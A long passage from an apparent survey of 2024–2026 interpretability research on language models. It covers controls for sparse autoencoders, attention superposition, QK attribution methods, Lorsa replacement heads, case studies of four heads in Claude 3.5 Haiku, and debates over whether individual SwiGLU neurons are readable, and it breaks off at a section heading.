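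In random networks, however, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. SAEs on trained models may therefore still find learned features, but a high description score alone doesn't show that they have. Heap and colleagues tested SAEs, not transcoders, and their result doesn't affect evidence like the Sacramento experiment, which depends on the model's answers. It does weaken any claim that clear labels on most of a CLT's features show that the CLT has captured the model's computation.

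*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole field needs such controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" brain regions, because the usual analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, many of the model's internal measurements correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction removes these false findings. A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same measurements equally well, which a larger sample won't fix. The paper recommends comparing every result with what the same method finds in a randomised or partly trained copy of the model, and reporting the uncertainty.

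Studies using attribution graphs already meet some of these demands. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they ran the interventions, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results. Ameisen and colleagues checked that influence in the graph predicts the effect of removing a feature better than simpler measures, such as the feature's activation. The layers and strengths of the interventions were chosen less strictly, based on what produced an effect. A useful control would be to replace the "Texas" features with randomly chosen groups of the same size and strength, and count how often the model still names a state capital.

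## Experiments on attention: why a head attends where it does

An attribution graph can show that a head brought "Texas" over from an earlier word, but Ameisen and colleagues copied the head's attention weight from the original model and held it constant. Several groups have since tried to explain the weight itself. They also had to deal with the possibility that a head is the wrong unit to explain. If functions are tangled across heads, as they seem to be across neurons, no short description of a single head will be correct.

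### One function in several heads, several functions in one

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that the functions of a model's attention layers don't match its heads one to one. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicts that one function can involve several heads and that one head can take part in several functions. As an example of the second, the paper cites successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also complete acronyms and copy words. By their account, a 2024 inspection of the heads in GPT-2 left more than 90% of them uninterpreted. If so, heads were about as hard to interpret as neurons when researchers didn't choose which ones to study.

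A function could be split across two heads so that studying either one alone would miss it. In an example with invented numbers, both heads read the same feature, which has strength 1 at a person's name and also at a place. Head 1 puts half its weight on each word and passes the feature on, so it writes 0.5 from the name and 0.5 from the place. Head 2 puts all its weight on the place and writes −0.5. The contributions from the place cancel, so together the heads move the feature only from the name. A researcher who looked only at head 1 would conclude that it doesn't distinguish names from places, and one who looked only at head 2 would think that names play no part.

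*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares heads with neurons to explain why a head with several jobs is not enough to prove superposition. A neuron always writes the same vector, so if it responds to both citations and Korean text, later layers need other neurons to tell which of the two was present. This dependence on other neurons is what makes it superposition. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, so it can put the results of different jobs in different directions, and later layers can tell them apart without any other head.

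The strict form of the hypothesis therefore needs a function that is hard to see in any one head and becomes clear only when several heads are taken together. Luger and colleagues suspect that such functions exist but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real large language model. (Bushnaq and colleagues describe weight pieces that span several heads.)

*An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* gives a plausible reason why models might spread a function over interfering heads. Once a head's attention weight is set, what it copies from a word depends only on the vector at that word. The paper argues that training pushes a model to spread the function when the right thing to copy also depends on words the head is not attending to.

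### What Anthropic tried in 2024 and 2025

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah recalled that a year earlier attention superposition would have seemed "a very tertiary challenge", well behind superposition in general. Researchers had since used SAEs to make progress on general superposition, and Anthropic's interpretability team had made attention superposition a priority, partly because of a toy model.

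The toy model appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024. The team generated five artificial heads, each with a sparse attention pattern and a sparse OV circuit, and trained a model to imitate all five with only two heads, each a weighted mixture of the five. The mixing weights formed a geometric arrangement much like those Elhage, Hume and colleagues had found for features. When the OV circuits were dense, signs of superposition mostly disappeared. The two heads received mixed attention patterns directly, so the experiment did not test whether real heads could produce such patterns from their own queries and keys.

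In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues published *Progress on Attention*, which they asked readers to treat like preliminary results from a lab meeting. In their most ambitious attempt, they trained a replacement layer with many heads to imitate a real attention layer, with a penalty for complicated QK and OV circuits. A few of the heads were interpretable, but the training was complicated and never worked well enough. They then turned to simpler experiments on parts of the problem.

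The most productive of these was the multi-token transcoder, a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature works in three steps.

1. An encoder computes the feature's strength at every earlier position, much as an SAE would.
2. A learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns carries those strengths to later positions.
3. A decoder writes the feature's vector there.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these with 100,000 features on layers of an 18-layer model, and many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attended to whatever was surprising, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code stopped repeating.

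They then restricted each feature to a single head. At the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked words that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues called this a moderate update towards attention superposition. It is hard to draw a stronger conclusion, because a feature that can draw on every head has more freedom to fit the data than one tied to a single head. It would also do better if several heads did the same job in parallel and each could be understood on its own. This may be why the 2025 report described "significant evidence" while Luger and colleagues, at the same company a year later, still wanted one confirmed case.

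Other results suggested that functions are also spread across layers. At the same error, an SAE trained on value vectors (the vectors that heads average) from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. Jermyn and colleagues chose those layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other pairs might overlap less.

Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so none of these experiments explains where a head attends. Jermyn and colleagues considered this the main remaining problem. They trained query features and key features in pairs, let each query feature interact only with its own partner, and added up the resulting scores. With one direction per feature, they struggled to get the error in the attention patterns down to about 25% without using too many features at once. However many features they allowed,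 nearly all of the contribution came from roughly a thousand induction features. Some of these went beyond literal copying and matched surnames, or syllables that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues came to suspect that a reasonable number of one-dimensional matches can't reproduce the attention patterns of real heads.

### An attention score as a sum over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, left the heads as they were and expanded their scores instead. Take x as the vector at the attending position and y as the vector at the position it might attend to. An SAE rewrites each as a sum of features plus a remainder:

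x = Σ aᵢ fᵢ + remainder

y = Σ bⱼ gⱼ + remainder

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are feature directions, and aᵢ and bⱼ are their strengths. Since the score is a dot product of Qx and Ky, it multiplies out into one term for each pair of features:

score(x, y) = Σ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ + terms involving a remainder

wᵢⱼ = (Q fᵢ) · (K gⱼ) / √d

The strengths change with the text, while wᵢⱼ comes from the head's weights. (Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so their wᵢⱼ also depends on position.) Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions and list them by size.

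One prompt from Kamath and colleagues mentions visits to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends partway through the next sentence, after "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". The heads that carry the answer attend from the last "Mary" to "Sue". The table uses the kinds of features the researchers found in this example, but its numbers are invented.

| Feature at the last "Mary" | With "comes after 'Mary'" at "Sue" (strength 2) | With "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (strength 2) |
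|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (strength 2) | 2 × 2 × 0.9 = 3.6 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (strength 1.5) | 1.5 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 1.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

The four terms add to 5.5. If the remainders contribute 0.5, the score is 6. Most of the score comes from an ordinary induction match, and a smaller part from a separate match between two aunts' names.

If the head compared only one number from each position, each entry would be a row number times a column number, and the two diagonals would have equal products. The products are 3.6 × 1.5 = 5.4 and, for the near-zero cross terms, 0.4 × 0 = 0, so the head must compare at least two numbers from each position. Kamath and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the real heads, but called even this picture "a dramatic oversimplification" because other pairs also contributed. For instance, a constant term on the query side favoured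 names of any kind.

The number of terms grows quickly with the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs of features for one pair of words, while an MLP feature has only 100 direct inputs from the features at its own position.

Researchers can also expand attention scores without an SAE. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, split each score according to which earlier head or MLP layer produced each part of the vector, and worked backwards from the answer to the words of the prompt. On 100 sentences of the indirect object task, their method gave the correct name the most credit in 97% of cases in GPT-2 small. The method needs no extra training, but its terms are the outputs of whole components, which a person can't read directly.

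### The other candidates for attention

The weight "Sue" gets depends on the scores of all the other words as well as its own score of 6, because the softmax compares them. If the only other word scored 2, "Sue" would get 98% of the weight. If that word also scored 6, "Sue" would get half. Explaining why a head attended to one word can therefore require explaining why it gave the rest little weight. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the scores at every position, including the negative terms, but had no automatic way to pick out the ones that mattered.

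*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already found that negative terms are important. Whether a head attended strongly to a word seemed to depend on the balance between a few large positive terms and a few large negative ones. The paper's tracing method, however, used only the positive terms and covered only heads that put at least half their attention weight on one word.

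Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, account for competition between words by subtracting the average score of all the other words from the attended word's score. In the two-word example, this gives 6 − 2 = 4. The difference is still a sum, so it can be split into terms. They then use a singular value decomposition to rewrite the head's QK matrix as a sum of simple one-dimensional comparisons, and look for the smallest set of comparisons that accounts for the difference. These sets were consistently small, and interfering with the corresponding directions changed how well the model performed. Averaging hides some of the competition, since one high-scoring word among a hundred low-scoring ones barely changes the average but can take half the attention weight. Tassis and Crovella (2026) extended the method to extract circuits from a single run of the model,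 with no substitute layers.

A head can be complicated even if it uses only a few comparisons on each prompt. The head in the example might use two comparisons for aunts and a different two for cities. A description of the head on all inputs would have to include every comparison it ever uses.

### What the attributions explained

To add QK attributions to an attribution graph, Kamath and colleagues needed to know which heads carried each edge. Features several layers apart can be connected by too many chains of heads to check, so they put an SAE on the residual stream at every layer so that no edge crosses more than one attention layer. The drawback is that paths through MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are.

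With the expanded graphs, the researchers could answer some questions that they could not answer with the earlier ones. In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads that carried "B" to the answer had high scores because of "correct answer" features at 1945. These heads always tended somewhat to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the text called for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features at B and injected them at another option, the model's answer changed. They could not work out in detail how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other words.

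In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads attended to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the second kind of feature from the keys stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and it predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, probably because later heads compensated for the altered ones. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

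Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and wrote something like "plausible property". Another group did so when they clashed, and wrote something like "discordant statement". Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads reacted to whether 18 + 5 = 23 was right. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with "yellow". In this case the model answered mainly through the matching in these heads, which a graph with frozen attention would have missed.

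Kamath and colleagues named heads for what they did on the prompt under study and didn't expect the names to fit on other prompts. An edge may also involve too many heads to name. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a GPT-2 example in which the relevant edges ran through more than forty heads. After further training to make the model's attention sparse, five heads were enough.

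### Replacing attention with thousands of narrow heads

He and colleagues returned to the idea of a replacement layer. Their method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), trains a substitute for an attention layer that has hundreds of times as many heads. Each Lorsa head reads one direction and writes one direction. Its strength at position i is

z(i) = Σ A(i, j) · (v · xⱼ)

where A(i, j) is its attention weight on position j, xⱼ is the vector there and v is the direction it reads. At each position, the layer keeps the heads with the greatest strengths, multiplies each one's output direction by its strength, and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared difference from the original layer's output.

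| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Weights per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Weights per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, but the table also shows a compromise. He and colleagues wanted each head to match on a single direction, just as it reads and writes on one, but performance dropped considerably when they narrowed the QK circuits. They therefore kept those circuits as wide as the original ones and had groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share each of them. As a result, the copying is much simpler than in the original model, but the matching is about as complicated.

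Lorsa heads in Pythia were roughly as easy to describe as SAE features. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. One head in the sixth layer continued repeated phrases only when the next word was "you". Its function was split almost equally between two of the original heads, both of which did induction. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, about 25% of Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads in this way. This isn't yet the confirmed case of superposition that Luger and colleagues asked for, because both of the original heads behind the "you" head could already be understood on their own.

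In Llama, a family of Lorsa heads fetched numbers for arithmetic. For "36+62=", three heads brought over the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three heads did the same for 62.

Lorsa's reconstruction was imperfect. Its errors tended to be large in the same layers and on the same tokens as the errors of SAEs trained on the same attention layers, and to point in similar directions, so both methods may be missing the same things. Most Lorsa heads were never active. He and colleagues also looked for pairs of Lorsa heads in which one prepares the keys or queries for the other, as in the two-step induction mechanism, but found none.

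The same group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, later combined Lorsa with transcoders to build what it calls complete replacement models, which substitute for both the attention and the MLP layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in April, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that anyone could use Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, to generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights. The release labels each Lorsa layer as having 16,000 heads, with 64 active at a time (for example, on Neuronpedia's page for layer 13).

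In these graphs, Lorsa heads appear as their own nodes between the MLP features, so a researcher looking at the Dallas prompt can see which attention step carried the information and from which words. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that selecting one of these nodes shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention score. This addresses what frozen attention left unexplained, at least in form. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the substitutes reproduce Qwen3-1.7B or how much its predictions worsen with all of them in place, so it is difficult to say how much of the model's attention the readable nodes account for. The older design also remains in use. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues described Circuit Tracer, the best-known tool for making such graphs, as replacing the MLP layers and keeping the model's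 own attention.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues instead looked closely at four ordinary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with mixed success. Their tool, HeadVis, shows where a head attends across a large body of text, which words it attends to most and which pairs of features produce its attention scores.

The first was an induction head that matches by sound. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The main query-side feature represented an "ee" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature represented a line break after such a sound. The head then copied the line break as a literal induction head would, so it differed from literal induction only in the QK circuit. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first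 item of one list with the first item of another.

Earlier work had described the second head as measuring the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also did two unrelated jobs. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second part to the first. It did the same with long words such as "interpretability", which the tokenizer splits into "interpret" and "ability". Luger and colleagues projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions in which they varied most, and the three jobs formed separate clusters. Nearly all the examples they looked at belonged to one of the three.

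The researchers' explanation was incomplete even for this head, the clearest of the polysemantic heads they had found. The feature pairs suggested that, for years, the head attends from any three-digit ending to a preceding "1", which would cover 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the attributions for single examples had showed any sign of this limit. The researchers found it because a year is one of the few inputs they could test across its whole range.

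Kamath and colleagues had come across the third head in their multiple-choice example. None of the passages on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It also took part in classifying the sentiment of a text and in continuing a dialogue between two speakers. In each case it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant, and then copy it. The features differed each time, and the "multiple-choice" query feature was never active together with the "sentiment" key feature. But the head's key matrix mapped many such features, nearly at right angles in the residual stream, to similar vectors. The head's activations also formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

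Luger and colleagues guess that this head has a single, very general function, but they had looked at only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test. "It attends to whatever is relevant" would fit almost any head that helps produce the right answer. One can't count exceptions to it without an independent way to tell what is relevant to the model.

The fourth head mostly attended between places, people and teams, in ways that made little sense at first. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team people most associate him with. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a certain country when one is not. In 98% of these, the head attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others,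 compared with 20% expected by chance.

The head's weights were consistent with this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key matrices were applied, the average fell to −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it was close to zero. The head therefore gives a country's own cities low scores, which leaves more attention for the foreign city.

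The rule was much less useful on ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. In one passage, about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the original weight.

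An explanation based on the 185 sentences alone would have failed to account for much of what the head does, even with a short rule, a success rate of 98% and a mechanism in the weights. Many earlier descriptions of heads rest on the same kind of evidence, often with less support from the weights.

### Copying and matching

These experiments suggest that a head's OV circuit is much better understood than its QK circuit, so they only partly support the impression, left by early successes, that attention was the understood half of a language model. The OV circuit often does something simple. The rhyming head and the answer-selection head both copied content much as a literal induction head does, and Lorsa can work with OV circuits that read and write a single direction. There are exceptions, such as the heads that turn "banana" into "plausible property". As Luger and colleagues note, a drawback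 of breaking copying into single directions is that it splits one general behaviour into many narrow ones. Lorsa, for example, found separate induction heads for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian.

The QK circuit is usually the harder part to explain. It can match words by sound, by relevance or because one does not belong, and earlier heads may have moved the features it acts on to words where no reader would look for them. Attempts to reduce it to one-dimensional matches have so far lost too much accuracy. The literal induction head that researchers explained in 2021 used a very simple match, between two copies of the same token.

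By 2026 the comparison with MLP layers had partly reversed. Luger and colleagues write that transcoders reproduce much of an MLP layer's computation with sparse features, however imperfectly, and that for an attention layer "we don't know how to do the analogous thing". They give a reason to expect this difference to last. One direction determines what activates a transcoder feature and another determines what it writes, so a person can study the feature from a list of inputs and a list of effects. A unit of attention has to relate two positions and may need many dimensions to do so. HeadVis uses a dictionary of 10 million features, which gives one head 100 trillion possible pairs of query and key features, so a usable explanation has to describe them with a rule instead of listing them.

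Luger and colleagues picked these four heads because they were instructive, and so tiny a sample doesn't show what share of heads in a large model resist explanation. The line-width head would be a good test of whether a better explanation is possible. Luger and colleagues propose replacing it with three heads, one for years, one for long words and one for line breaks, and checking whether the three together reproduce its output.

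## Surveys of individual neurons in large models

Researchers built SAEs and transcoders because they had mostly given up on reading neurons directly. In four studies from 2026, researchers returned to neurons, this time in models with billions of weights, and all four studies found them far easier to work with than the 2023 ratings had suggested. Critics have accepted many of the measurements, but they dispute how much the results depend on the counting method and whether a set of readable neurons explains the model.

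### The gated neuron

A neuron in GPT-2 has two vectors of weights. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) calls them the key, which determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the value, which the neuron writes to the residual stream. The Llama and Qwen models in the 2026 studies use a different design called SwiGLU (Swish-gated linear unit), in which every neuron has three vectors. If x is the vector that the layer receives, and g, u and w are the neuron's own vectors, then

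activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

output = activation × w

The first factor, the gate, uses SiLU (also known as Swish), which turns a number z into z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The result is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is far below zero. The second factor, here called the input value, has no nonlinear function and can be positive or negative.

| Gate value, g · x | Input value, u · x | SiLU of the gate value | Activation |
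|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.3 |

A gated neuron writes little when its gate is closed. When the gate is open, it can write a large multiple of w or of −w, and these can have unrelated effects on the model's predictions, so the neuron may need two descriptions. An older, ungated neuron needs only one because it has no strong negative side. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs separately and calls each one a pole. Arora and colleagues also label the signs separately, so L23/N8079− means the negative side of neuron 8,079 in layer 23.

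The vector w is the same on every text. Only its sign and strength change.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Most earlier ratings were based only on the passages that make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also considers what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. It fires on a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron adds "John" in both cases, but it would count as polysemantic if judged only by those inputs.

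A 2024 automatically generated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. The sign of its activation could also mislead a researcher. The neuron's gate is open only when the activation is negative, so it adds −w, and looking up the tokens that w promotes would give the wrong ones.

To interpret a vector in the middle of a network, a researcher has to know what the later layers do with it. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how small changes at one layer affect what comes later and averages these effects over many positions. This gives one linear map per layer, which translates a vector into the concepts it represents. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and described an improved version that mostly discards those values.

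Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the cases they sampled, or fewer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If that holds generally, researchers can compare neurons from different layers without working out a separate code for each layer.

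The 1% figure counts cases, not neurons, and concerns only what neurons write, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have one job. A neuron has a single output vector, so it cannot write "John" in one context and "engine" in another, except by changing sign. But its gate and input value can respond to any mixture of contexts. The "John" neuron has a simple output, but fully explaining it also requires showing how g and u pick out both the Gospel and the password program. Similarly, what an attention head copies is usually easier to describe than where it attends.

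Shone and Dunlap also studied factual recall, which Nanda and colleagues had tried and failed to explain in 2023. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron stores the fact. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to it. The model seems to reach a fact by several routes, each of which a person can interpret. This is real progress in understanding what the neurons contribute, but it is less clear that it explains the lookup itself, since a list of relevant contributions doesn't show how a particular name activates the right neurons.

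### Why one neuron responds to several things

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most polysemantic neurons are less mixed than they look. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and they could not yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of weights.

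He attributes the offshoots to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something closely related, and then to something closely related to that. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think training had combined a spelling pattern and a phrase at random.

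If superposition explains why a neuron has several uses, the combination of uses should be close to arbitrary, and a researcher who knows one use should be able to infer almost nothing about the others. If neurons instead grow by recursive generalization, their uses should be related, at least through intermediate steps that a researcher can find by looking at earlier stages of training.

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which researchers found the best-known polysemantic neurons. One of them responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape shared by both. He also re-examined a circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons.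 They had thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another example and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata then retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that the field has since adopted to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks still did not mix unrelated things, but they covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had a neuron for each kind.

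This is good evidence that faults in the architecture, rather than a shortage of neurons, made InceptionV1 hard to read. It is weaker evidence about language models, which must store far more miscellaneous facts than an image classifier. The result also does not address superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so 112 neurons write to the stream per dimension. Their output vectors must overlap, even if each neuron is readable.

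Cammarata's 90% depends on someone deciding which uses of a neuron are related, and a person looking for a connection can often find one, since almost any two objects share some shape. One could check the estimate by showing raters sets of uses, some from a single neuron and some mixed from several, without saying which were which, and comparing how often they found a connection in each kind. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. He thinks this choice matters little and asks readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. He considers why things share a neuron much more important than how many neurons meet the threshold.

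Weak activations affect the estimate too. A neuron for the Titanic also fires faintly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines of the period. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in 2023, they sampled weak activations as often as strong ones, which would make a neuron like this look more mixed. Cammarata gives more weight to strong activations, and on that basis found that about 97% of the neurons in the small sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He also blames the tools, one of which assigned the Titanic neuron unrelated functions because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

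*Darkness Visible* (2026) reached a different conclusion about GPT-2. It found 27 neurons that were readable individually and classed about 3,040 as entangled, which together is about one layer's worth in the smallest version. The readable neurons controlled how the layer processed a token. The entangled ones held distributed knowledge, and the paper recommends SAEs for them. This finding and the earlier one could both be right, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has ungated neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that the switch to gated neurons may have let models hold more features without having more neurons active at a time.

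### How many neurons a prediction needs

If only a few neurons matter on any one token, a researcher can ignore the rest when explaining what the model does there. Arora and colleagues tested whether this holds for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should assign a higher probability to "like" than to "likes", and changing "managers" to "manager" should reverse this. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the important neurons and 40 more to test them.

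Researchers ablated neurons by replacing each one's activation with its average. They tested whether each set of neurons was sufficient and necessary by measuring how much of the gap between the two verb scores remained. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and with about 200 the sufficiency and necessity scores were both nearly perfect. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

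Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues traced the SAEs' advantage to two choices. Those comparisons had treated each number in the MLP layer's output vector as a neuron, but each of those numbers mixes many of the layer's real neurons. Using the activations before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap came from the method for estimating each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, adds up the effect of many small changes and is noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which temporarily treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass through the network.

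Another advantage of neurons over trained dictionaries is that they are parts of the original model, so they introduce no reconstruction error. An attribution graph of neurons therefore has no error terms that could hide important paths. But RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so these graphs are no better than the transcoder graphs at explaining why a head attends where it does.

Grammar questions with two possible answers are a narrow test. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion weights, predicts text in general when most of its neuron activations are missing. On every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. The remaining neurons differ from token to token, so this doesn't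 mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

They describe the 2.9% rise in loss as modest, but a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained, a 2.9% rise would bring the loss from 2.71 to 2.79. That is between the losses of two of their substitutes, one that recovered 82.4% of pretraining compute and one that recovered 26.9%. The relationship between loss and compute would be different for Qwen, but the weak activations may well matter more than the 2.9% figure suggests.

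*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number they had to keep still rose, because larger models have so many more neurons.

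| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

An explanation of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would fill more than 5,700 pages, with one line for each of the 286,000 neurons and 50 lines to a page. These counts are upper limits, because selecting neurons by the strength of their activations is crude. A weakly active neuron with a long output vector can matter more than a strongly active one with a short vector, and a method like RelP might need fewer neurons. Still, the difference in tasks mostly explains why the count was 170,000 for the 8-billion-weight Granite model but about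 200 for agreement in a Llama model of the same size. Arora and colleagues had to preserve only the gap between two verbs, and they set the other neurons to their average activations instead of zero.

inneratom-ai also questioned the 92.2%. The Qwen model has one shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting its neurons, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is more than the headline figure implies but still a small minority.

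Another objection applies to mixtures of experts in general, because a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. If the router sends mostly legal text to one expert, any neuron in that expert will look specialized in law. In two other models, inneratom-ai used a standard clustering method instead of the router to sort the tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They concluded that much of the apparent cleanness in those models came from the router's sorting. They had not run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. This objection applies less to Cammarata's estimate of 90%, because Qwen3-32B has no experts and he found the two kinds of model roughly similar.

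### Descriptions put to the test

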